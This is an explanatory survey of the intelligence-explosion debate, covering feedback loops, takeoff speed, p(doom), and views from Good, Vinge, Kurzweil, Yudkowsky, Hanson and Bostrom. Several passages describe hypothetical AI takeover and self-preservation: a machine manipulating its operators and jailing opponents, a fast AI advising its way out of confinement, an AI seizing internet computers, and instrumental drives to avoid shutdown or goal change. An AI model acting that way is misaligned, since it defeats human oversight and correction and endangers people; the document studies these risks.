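# Optimism and pessimism about an intelligence explosion

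## What an intelligence explosion is and what people disagree about

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the research that improves AI, so that years of progress happen in months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and for decades mostly philosophers, science-fiction writers and a few computer scientists discussed it. By 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI systems were discussing it as something that might happen within a few years. Some people expect it to bring cures for most diseases and enormous wealth, others expect it to kill everyone, and others doubt that it will happen.

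### The feedback loop

Researchers develop AI systems by proposing changes to a model (the program at the core of such a system), writing the code, training the new version on large amounts of data, running experiments on it and deciding what to try next. All of this is intellectual work, so a sufficiently capable AI system could do it too. That system could help build a successor that is better at AI research, the successor could help build another in less time, and so on.

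Writers call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they use the term in different senses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves it in *When AI builds itself* (2026) for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Ramez Naam complains in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that other people stretch it to cover any AI tool that makes human researchers more productive. AI companies already use such tools every day, but no AI system builds its own successor with full autonomy, so a claim that self-improvement "has begun" is unclear unless the speaker says which sense they mean.

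The loop could be so strong because AI researchers can be copied. Training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, according to *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), so a company that has just trained its first automated researcher already has the computers to run a great many copies at once, day and night. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that these copies also have an advantage over a large human staff, because copying a digital system also copies its memory, and identical copies can pool what each has learned without having to explain it to one another. But a thousand extra researchers do not produce a thousand times the research if they all wait for the same computers. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, list the time, computing power and energy that experiments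 need among the factors most likely to dampen an explosion.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how much each round yields. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which followed a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, describes several ways this could go. AI might begin by making research 20 percent faster, take over more of the work with each generation, and eventually make research 10, then 100, then 1,000 times faster, while human understanding of the process drops toward zero. Or AI might do more and more of the work while each round yields too little to drive the next, so that progress levels off.

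Some of the work may also resist automation. If AI does nine-tenths of the research instantly and people do the remaining tenth at their old speed, the whole process runs only ten times faster, however clever the AI becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The workshop's participants disagreed about whether such limits would last, and they doubted that evidence would settle the question in advance. Someone who expected slow progress could point out that the models of 2025 had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, and someone who expected fast progress could answer that the problem was in the software tools around the models and that better tools would soon fix it.

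### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the techniques that get more out of a finished model. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading system. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and better chips allow larger training runs and more copies of the AI. Factories then need many months to print enough of the new chips to matter. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which means automating everything from mining the raw materials to running the factories, and a new factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in that order, since software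 work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect data on their own staff doing it, while chip production needs advanced robots. An explosion driven by software alone could be the most sudden, and would probably happen in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of the chips and algorithms. An explosion that needed all three loops would be more gradual and give a larger part to countries with a strong industrial base, such as China.

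### Superintelligence, takeoff speed, alignment and loss of control

Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, so a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition than most. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must finish in a tenth of the time or less. They add that even this system would not be omniscient or omnipotent, because physics and mathematics limit what any intelligence can do.

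Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months or less, and a slow one takes years or decades, but this boundary is a convention that not everyone shares. Davidson and colleagues decline to say how fast progress must be to count as an explosion. A 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, described by Hastings-Woodhouse, asked about technological progress becoming more than ten times faster over less than five years, which could happen without a fast takeoff. "Fast" can also mean that the pace of progress jumps once, when AI replaces the human researchers, and then holds steady, or that each advance comes sooner than the one before. Davidson and colleagues would call either an explosion if the resulting pace were high enough.

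Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. A very capable system can still pursue the wrong goals. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Misalignment and loss of control are dangerous mainly in combination, because people can retrain or switch off a badly aligned system as long as they control it. According to Toner and colleagues, recursive self-improvement could weaken that control because fewer people would see how the research is done, and everyone would have less time to notice a problem before the next generation of systems arrived. Anthropic says it is unsure how alignment would fare under recursive self-improvement. Its models might find solutions that people have missed, or the rare faults in present models might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

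### Will it happen, how fast, and how will it end?

Arguments about an intelligence explosion tend to conflate whether AI will come to build its own successors, how quickly it would then surpass human ability, and whether people would be better or worse off afterward. Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. For example, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. His forecast addresses the first question, but not how long it would then take to reach superintelligence or what would happen to people afterward.

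In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) writes that people who work on AI safety commonly believe that self-improvement is imminent, that superintelligence will follow quickly, and that it will transform the world soon after. He thinks a person can agree with them about where AI is heading without agreeing about how soon it will get there. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, describes a chain of steps from handing AI a task, through automating whole processes and speeding up progress, to recursive self-improvement and finally an explosion. He holds that none of these steps implies the next.

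An optimist expects a fast transition to end well, a pessimist expects it to end in disaster, and a doubter thinks a fast transition is unlikely, whatever its outcome would be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to the optimist's position. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Yudkowsky, who comes close to the pessimist's position, has warned about superintelligence for two decades and published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025. Narayanan comes close to the doubter's position and gave his fullest account of it in a conference lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

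| | Will AI build its own successors? | How fast would it leave people behind? | How would it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist: Dario Amodei | Yes, and it has started | Very fast, unless companies and governments hold it back | Careful builders can make the risks very small. |
| Pessimist: Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | Potentially very fast | Superhuman AI would kill everyone. |
| Doubter: Arvind Narayanan | Perhaps soon, in a laboratory | Slowly, with effects that take decades | People can stay in charge if they use AI to extend their own abilities. |

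Amodei fits his row only with a qualification. He is optimistic about a transition that people manage, and he wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Like the pessimists, he thinks the loop, if left unchecked, could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei as proposing to slow to about 50, but changed that to about 85 after Amodei put numbers to the plan. Häggström wants to stop the car. Both men think the dangers are hard to see, but they disagree about whether anyone can proceed safely.

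Narayanan grants that a company might soon build an AI system that builds its own successor, but he expects the limits on what AI can do in the world to lie outside the laboratory. New medical treatments need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, and no amount of computation replaces them. Anthropic concedes much of this, granting in its own essay that an AI system cannot learn what a drug does over decades of use just by being more intelligent. People still disagree about how much depends on such slow processes. Some participants at Toner's workshop found it obvious that an AI system good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things, while others thought it would need costly new data and a long period of trial and error in every new field.

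Doubters reject different steps in the argument. Naam, usually an enthusiast for new technology, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objects to the first step. She argues that nobody can say which operations a machine would have to carry out to build a smarter machine, so the claim that machines will do it soon is pure speculation. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that by the same reasoning nobody could forecast any invention until it existed. The reply seems right, but it doesn't answer her narrower complaint about people's confidence in dates as near as 2030. Only evidence about AI research itself can settle that.

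A slow takeoff does not guarantee a good outcome either. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that smarter-than-human AI could threaten human survival with or without an explosion, and that an explosion would make things worse mainly by leaving safety measures no time to work. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, calls himself agnostic about the speed. When introducing the essay, he remarked that the AI of 2040 will look godlike either way. In a later Noahpinion post, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he questions whether the debate over self-improvement is the right one to have.

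### What a stated p(doom) claims

People often summarize their view as one number, their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The number is a degree of belief, because there are no past intelligence explosions from which to calculate how often they end badly. It means little until the speaker says which catastrophe it covers and by what date.

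A person's p(doom) depends on which outcomes they count as doom. Prakash Narayanan (a former investment banker, not the Princeton professor) said in a November interview, Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* (2026), that he expected recursive self-improvement within a year. He put his p(doom) by 2050 at "literally zero," but he also saw a 5 percent chance that silicon bodies would replace all human bodies by then. Many people would count that as doom, and by their definition his p(doom) was 5 percent.

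Time spans matter as much. Suppose someone thinks the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent in each year that the world survives. In December 2026, that person should put the risk at about 4 percent by the end of 2030 and about 52 percent by the end of the century. Two people who share this belief would seem to disagree sharply if they had different deadlines in mind.

People with different views can also have the same p(doom). One person may think an explosion is only 10 percent likely but has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster if it happens, while another thinks an explosion is 50 percent likely but has a 10 percent chance of ending that way. Leaving aside disasters that happen without an explosion, both have a p(doom) of 5 percent. The first doubts that an explosion will happen but is pessimistic about what would follow, while the second is close to an optimist, and they would probably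 want quite different policies.

Some people object to p(doom) estimates. Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. A p(doom) therefore includes a guess about human conduct as well as one about the technology, so someone who expects strict safety laws can give a much lower figure than someone who expects none, even if they agree on everything technical.

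## First hopes and fears, 1965 to 2005

Mathematicians were discussing machines that build better machines before I. J. Good named the process an "intelligence explosion". John von Neumann told a university audience in 1949 that automata above a certain level of complexity could produce others more capable than themselves, and that this process could become explosive. In 1951 Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Both remarks appear in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI. Good and Turing had talked about intelligent machines while working on German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, according to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the filmmaker James Barrat's book *Our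 Final Invention*.

### A machine that designs machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than its builders could, and therefore one better than itself. That machine could design a still better one, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

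The first step of Good's argument is the strongest. If people can build a machine that outdoes them at everything, that machine can very probably improve on their design. But in his famous paragraph, Good gave no reason to expect the second improvement to be as large or as quick as the first. Yudkowsky later tried to fill this gap with his work on the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

Good also explained why anyone would build the first machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it was easier to make people in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price.

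He had already sketched a route in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and the level of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than ever before.

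Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, perhaps because a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organize, but he thought a ceiling was unlikely. The editor was more doubtful, and wrote in a note at the end of the essay that even a very good artificial intelligence might fail to solve some scientific problems for a long time, and that human scientists might keep an advantage on them because some experiences do not translate into machine language. Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century.

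### Survival or extinction

Good's 1965 paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat connects this with Good's belief that only better thinking could save people from the nuclear arms race and the other troubles of the Cold War. Good had already seen computing machines help to win a war. In 1962 he imagined machines that would give useful political and economic advice. He added that they would need to, because they would eliminate disease, causing overpopulation, and design cheap robots, causing unemployment.

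Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." People who quote his argument often leave out this condition. The condition is an odd basis for safety, since people would have to trust the advice of a machine they did not yet know how to control.

Good worried about this for decades. In 1959 he wrote that handing science over to machines could lead to utopia or human extinction, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also wanted the world to end up with only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each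 built one, he expected the two machines to hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together.

By 1970 Good had concluded that people could not rely on switching off the power to stop an ultraintelligent machine. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots and, if necessary, have its opponents imprisoned or executed. Good called for an association to study the safeguards. In 1982 he suggested that people might build the machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics, an idea that also appears in Yudkowsky's early thinking.

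In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good, then 82, its Computer Pioneer Award, and he wrote a third-person biographical note for the occasion. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but Barrat later got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant and friend. In the note, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction." He thought that "we are lemmings" and that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

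Barrat calls this a U-turn. Muehlhauser's timeline suggests a more gradual change, since Good had named extermination as a possible outcome almost forty years earlier. Good's view of people seems to have changed more than his view of machines. In 1962 he expected the machines of rival powers to make peace, but by 1998 he expected the rivalry to prevent people from controlling the machines. The 1998 passage is only a few sentences long and gives no further argument, so it is good evidence of what he came to suspect but weak evidence that he was right. He did not withdraw his argument that the explosion would happen.

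### Why Vinge thought prediction would fail

Competition also played a large part in the thinking of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, he forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

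Vinge relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he knew that comparisons with the brain were very uncertain. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons did far more computation than most people believed. If so, the computers of the day could be ten billion times too weak, and Vinge accepted that there might never be a singularity. Instead, progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware.

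Vinge based his expectation of speed on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would be as different from people as people are from animals. He thought people would be no more able to predict what happened next than a chimpanzee is able to predict what people will do. He called this point the singularity because people would have to discard their models of the world there. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first, because the futures they could not imagine used to lie millions of years ahead and now seemed close.

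Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity," a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity," a mind that is better in kind. He doubted that a thousand years of thinking by a dog, however fast, would add up to one human insight. But he thought even a weakly superhuman machine would be hard to contain. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers could plan for three years while a minute and a half passed for them, and would eventually offer helpful advice that also set him free. Vinge did not trust built-in rules either. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favor the dangerous machines. A country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first.

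Vinge thought that if nobody could prevent or confine such machines, the outcome might be "pretty bad," possibly including the physical extinction of the human race, though he gave no probability for extinction. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits, and complained that Good had not followed his own idea to its most disturbing consequences. He thought some outcomes might be scarier than extinction, such as a world in which the nearest things to human minds were components that did narrow tasks inside larger minds. Vinge's argument about prediction also weakens any confident forecast of disaster, including one based on his own analogies.

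He did think people could influence how the transition began. He recommended more research on amplifying human intelligence through networks and better links between people and computers, because improving human minds ought to be easier than building new ones from scratch. He had hoped this path would also be clearly safer, but he concluded only that it might give people more options. He worried that amplified individuals could become a sinister elite, and that humans have evolved to compete in deadly ways.

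### Merging with the machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was much more hopeful about joining people to machines. He based his forecasts on the steady exponential growth of computing power. In *Turing's Prophecy* he observed that every calculator and computer since 1890 falls on a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart. Memory for the same price had become about 16,000 times more powerful in 20 years, doubling about every 17 months.

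Kurzweil (2001) extended the pattern to technology in general and claimed that the rate of growth was itself growing. He expected the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. If the pace doubles every decade, from twice the 2001 pace in the first decade to 1,024 times in the tenth, the total is 20,460 years of progress. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted the singularity for 2045, according to the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*.

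Good described research passing at some point from people to a machine that outclasses them, while Kurzweil expected biological and nonbiological intelligence to merge gradually. Machines would improve year by year, and people would take each improvement into their lives and eventually into their bodies. His 2005 book describes tiny robots that enter the brain through the bloodstream and extend its abilities, and he also expected immortal people who live as software. He was optimistic because he thought people who became part of the superintelligence would not be its rivals. Even so, he called the coming period neither utopian nor dystopian, and he conceded in the book that nothing could give absolute protection against a powerful AI.

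The merger protects people only if it keeps pace with the machines. A company can copy an AI system and run it on faster chips, but connecting a brain to a computer is a medical problem. Vinge had pointed out in 1993 that even tapping the optic nerve would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes, and that adding a new high-speed connection to the brain would be far harder. If AI improved quickly before anyone solved this, a separate and superior intelligence would appear. The straight line on the chart does not rule that out, because it shows computing power for a given price, and a steady rise in computing power could still produce a sudden jump in what AI can do.

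### Whether intelligence brings morality

Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known pessimists, began as an optimist who wanted the explosion as soon as possible. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, one of a series of 2008 blog posts about his early views, he recalls coming across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, as a teenager, and knowing at once that he would spend his life creating one.

*Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) reproduced the opening of an essay by Yudkowsky. He assumed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and that computers do the work. The first doubling then takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Physical limits would end the process long before speed became infinite. Yudkowsky estimated that the singularity would come in 2021, and he wanted to reach it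 sooner.

He saw no danger because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring moral insight. He had used his own intelligence to work out his code of ethics, and nobody could explain a problem about cooperation to a chimpanzee, so he expected a superintelligence to be "supermoral." (Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who was working on artificial curiosity in the same decade, came to hope for safety from that trait instead.)

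In 1997 Yudkowsky turned the assumption into an argument that building a superintelligence had to be right, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let p be the probability that life has meaning, and V(a) the value of an action a if it does. If life has no meaning, every action is worth zero. Then

expected value of a = p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0

The second term is zero whatever anyone does, so people should act as if life has meaning. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to find out what that meaning is, so people should build a superintelligence to find out. Yudkowsky had an answer for anyone who feared that it would wipe out humanity. Either wiping out humanity was the right thing to do, or nothing was right, and then building the machine could not be wrong. (Some people do now defend replacement by AI as a good outcome.)

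Yudkowsky's answer left out a third possibility, that exterminating humanity would be wrong and the machine would do it anyway. He later traced the error to his unstated assumption that an argument able to compel any mind would be the same thing people mean by "right."

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organization now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI (2024), its goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky began to have doubts the same year, as he describes in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. It occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life had no meaning, and that Brian Atkins, who was paying for the work, was probably one of them. He still believed his theory, but he decided to give the AI a fallback morality in case the theory was wrong. For the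 first time he had to think about how a programmer would specify a morality.

By 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky was asking whether an AI would be benevolent or hostile. His plans changed much less than his theory. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how he gradually conceded points while still wanting to start writing code as soon as the institute had enough money.

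Yudkowsky gave up the old view in late 2002, after he found a more general way to think about intelligence. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection and with a physical effect, invented for a science-fiction story, that forced a particular outcome without any thought. He realized that all three steer the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes, and in *My Naturalistic Awakening* he calls anything that does this an optimization process. Such a process can steer toward any outcome, and skill at steering does not make it choose a good one. Philosophers later called a similar claim the orthogonality thesis. When Yudkowsky reexamined his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have killed everyone and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

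Yudkowsky still expected an intelligence explosion, but he no longer wanted to hurry toward it. He had argued for speed partly because other people might build something worse first. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he writes that he finally understood that even the best available project could kill everyone, and decided he should have refused to proceed until he knew it was safe. MIRI dates its own shift to the alignment problem to around 2003.

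Yudkowsky wrote this account about six years after the last of the events, and he warns that he is not sure of their order. One reader who remembered the period replied that most of the change had happened about a year earlier, but MIRI's account agrees with the broad outline. Another commenter, Roko, denied that every mind is an optimization process of the kind Yudkowsky had described, and said he had seen no evidence that minds which modify themselves tend to become one. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not fit the description well but kept his conclusion. Roko's objection does not affect the point that intelligence does not guarantee morality, which was enough to defeat the 1997 argument. It matters more for the stronger claim that a superintelligence would pursue some fixed goal at everyone's expense, because that depends on what sort of mind people build.

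## The argument that speed makes the danger worse, 2008 to 2018

By 2008 Yudkowsky believed that one badly designed AI could kill everyone. Whether people would have time to notice and fix a mistake depended on how fast the AI improved and whether anyone else could keep up. Late that year he argued about both questions with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog they shared. MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap from modest ability to overwhelming power. Yudkowsky expected one AI to make that leap alone, probably within weeks or less. Hanson expected AI to speed up the whole economy, with many firms and machines sharing the gains.

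### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden leap

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It planned to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and reveal itself only when it could undercut most other industries and in effect take over the world. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have been so far ahead on such an important technology, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and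 users, and he saw no reason why a small AI project would be an exception.

Yudkowsky found the comparison baffling. Engelbart's tools helped people work but did not change their brains. He thought nearly everything in history had followed this pattern, in which a process that hardly changes makes products at a growing rate because each product makes others possible. Natural selection produced cats, but cats do not improve natural selection, and human brains produced science, which has barely changed the structure of the brain. An AI that rewrote its own code would be changing the process itself.

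In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky compared this with the difference between collecting the interest on a bond and spending it on more bonds. If y is the AI's ability, t is time and m is a constant, then

without reinvestment: y = m × t

with reinvestment: dy/dt = m × y

The first equation gives steady growth and the second gives exponential growth. He thought a real AI would probably do neither. Its progress would either die out, because its improvements failed to lead to further ones, or explode. A gentle takeoff would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, and he thought that unlikely.

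A reader objected that the second equation works for any value of m, so a gentle takeoff needs no coincidence. That is true of the equation, but Yudkowsky's claim is easier to see in a more general one, dy/dt = m × y^p. Doublings of ability slow down if p is below 1 and speed up if p is above 1, in which case ability would become infinite on a definite date if nothing intervened. Only p = 1 gives steady doublings. But when p is close to 1, growth looks steady for a long time, and m still determines whether a doubling takes a day or a decade. So the argument makes a perfectly steady takeoff unlikely but doesn't show that a takeoff would be quick.

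Yudkowsky had a separate reason to expect speed. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. He considered that range narrow, and thought a process running on computers would most likely take less than a week or more than a century. Another reader pointed out that people would do all the early work on the AI and keep making its parts for some time, so human speeds would limit at least the beginning of the process.

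Yudkowsky also described ways an AI's abilities could jump without any change to its design. An AI might be improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It could then take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent more. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would run on all the extra machines. Human ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while an AI could spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. Yudkowsky compared gaining hardware this way to adding uranium to a pile until a chain reaction sustains itself.

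Hanson thought the scenario required an implausible amount of growth. To go from unimportant to able to take over the world in a week, an AI would have to double its capacity about sixty times, or once every three hours. Economists know of many loops in which one kind of progress speeds up another. Usually dozens of such factors interact, some slowing things down, and the result is ordinary exponential growth. A loop has to be very strong to outweigh the other factors.

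Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had combined several stages into one. He imagined some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then a rise of between a hundredfold and a millionfold until it could build molecular machines, and further growth after that. He added that his argument would still hold if the leap took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky said that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. By this point they disagreed less about how long the leap would take than about whether the leading project could stay hidden and ahead.

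Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what makes a mind intelligent. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, a mind's basic design, which a few deep insights could transform. Hanson had worked in AI for nine years and had never seen one reasonable architecture do enormously better than another, so he put more weight on the content that minds accumulate. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* suggested that the code of a real AI would be short and that the mind itself would be a vast collection of learned numbers, which the AI might find as hard to understand as people find the brain. Today's leading systems fit that description much better than they fit the picture of a program improving its own source code. They need enormous amounts of data and computing power, which supports Hanson's view. But one general training method has produced ability in a great many subjects, which is closer to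 what Yudkowsky expected.

### What economic history suggested about the next era

Hanson doubted the idea of a lone AI, but he did not expect slow change. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he divided human history into eras of roughly steady growth separated by sudden accelerations. For the earliest period, he used population as a stand-in for output because most people lived near subsistence.

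| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times | 10 by 2008 |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | About 3 weeks to 3 months | 60 to 250 times | Unknown |

Hanson's article gives "a week to a month" for the last row, but dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. He calculated that if the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. He guessed that the next era would begin around 2075 if the industrial era lasts for 16 doublings, as the earlier era of animal brain growth did.

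The forecast depends heavily on how one models the Industrial Revolution. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. One model adds separate growth curves and requires two of them for the industrial period, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. If the next speed-up resembles one of the earlier ones, this model gives a new doubling time of about 18 days to four years. The other model blends the curves so that one era can change gradually into the next. It treats industry as a single era with an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years and forecasts a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next era.

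Hanson preferred the second model, but later evidence has favored the first. He tested both by using only data up to 1900 to forecast how much the economy would grow by 2000. The first model forecast growth by a factor of 35 and the second by a factor of 22, while the actual factor was 37. The second model also put the halfway point of the industrial transition in 2020 and implied that output would then double about every 13 years, but world output was doubling about every 25 years. So his method suggests a big acceleration but leaves its size very uncertain.

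The pattern rests on two past transitions. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the extrapolation reasonable as a best guess, but finds no strong reason to expect eras of growth to follow any pattern. Some researchers think history shows one long acceleration instead of separate eras, which would also point to explosive growth this century. The data may be too poor to decide between the two views. A commenter on Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had fitted such curves himself, doubted that fancy mathematics gave more insight than verbal debate.

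Hanson also used history to argue that the gains would not go to a single winner. In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Debate, Again*, he counts the arrival of humans, farming and industry as the only sudden and lasting increases in the world's growth rate over the last few million years. Each spread its gains more equally than the one before, and he attributes all three mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. The ability to redesign one's own mind would be a new factor, but dozens of new factors have appeared without causing such a jump. Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis," because each side can always find another comparison that favors it. Hanson answered that he did not believe in one true analogy, and that he preferred concepts economists had tested for decades to ones Yudkowsky had just made up.

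Hanson thought the most likely cause of the next era was software copies of human brains, which companies could mass-produce as workers. Human wages might fall too low to live on, but people who owned land or businesses would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. He did not expect war, because machines that were part of the economy would have as little reason to exterminate people as tall people have to murder short ones. Yudkowsky feared even this gradual takeoff, because he thought AIs would coordinate easily and cut people out of their legal system, leaving human property rights unprotected.

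### Bostrom's argument that there is only one chance

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these worries a more systematic form in his book *Superintelligence*. He described the pace of a takeoff with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Past some point the system supplies most of it, so every improvement increases the effort available for the next. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises as fast as the effort, progress continues at the same pace. Bostrom thought a takeoff, once it began, would probably be explosive, but not every part of his argument about danger depends on this.

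1. **The orthogonality thesis.** Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could care about nothing except calculating digits of pi.
2. **Instrumental convergence.** Most final goals give an agent reason to seek the same intermediate things, such as resources, greater intelligence, protection from being shut down, and protection from having its goals changed. A machine that wants digits of pi cannot calculate them while it is switched off, and it can calculate more of them with more computers.
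3. **A decisive lead.** The first system to become superintelligent may get so far ahead that no rival or government can stop it.
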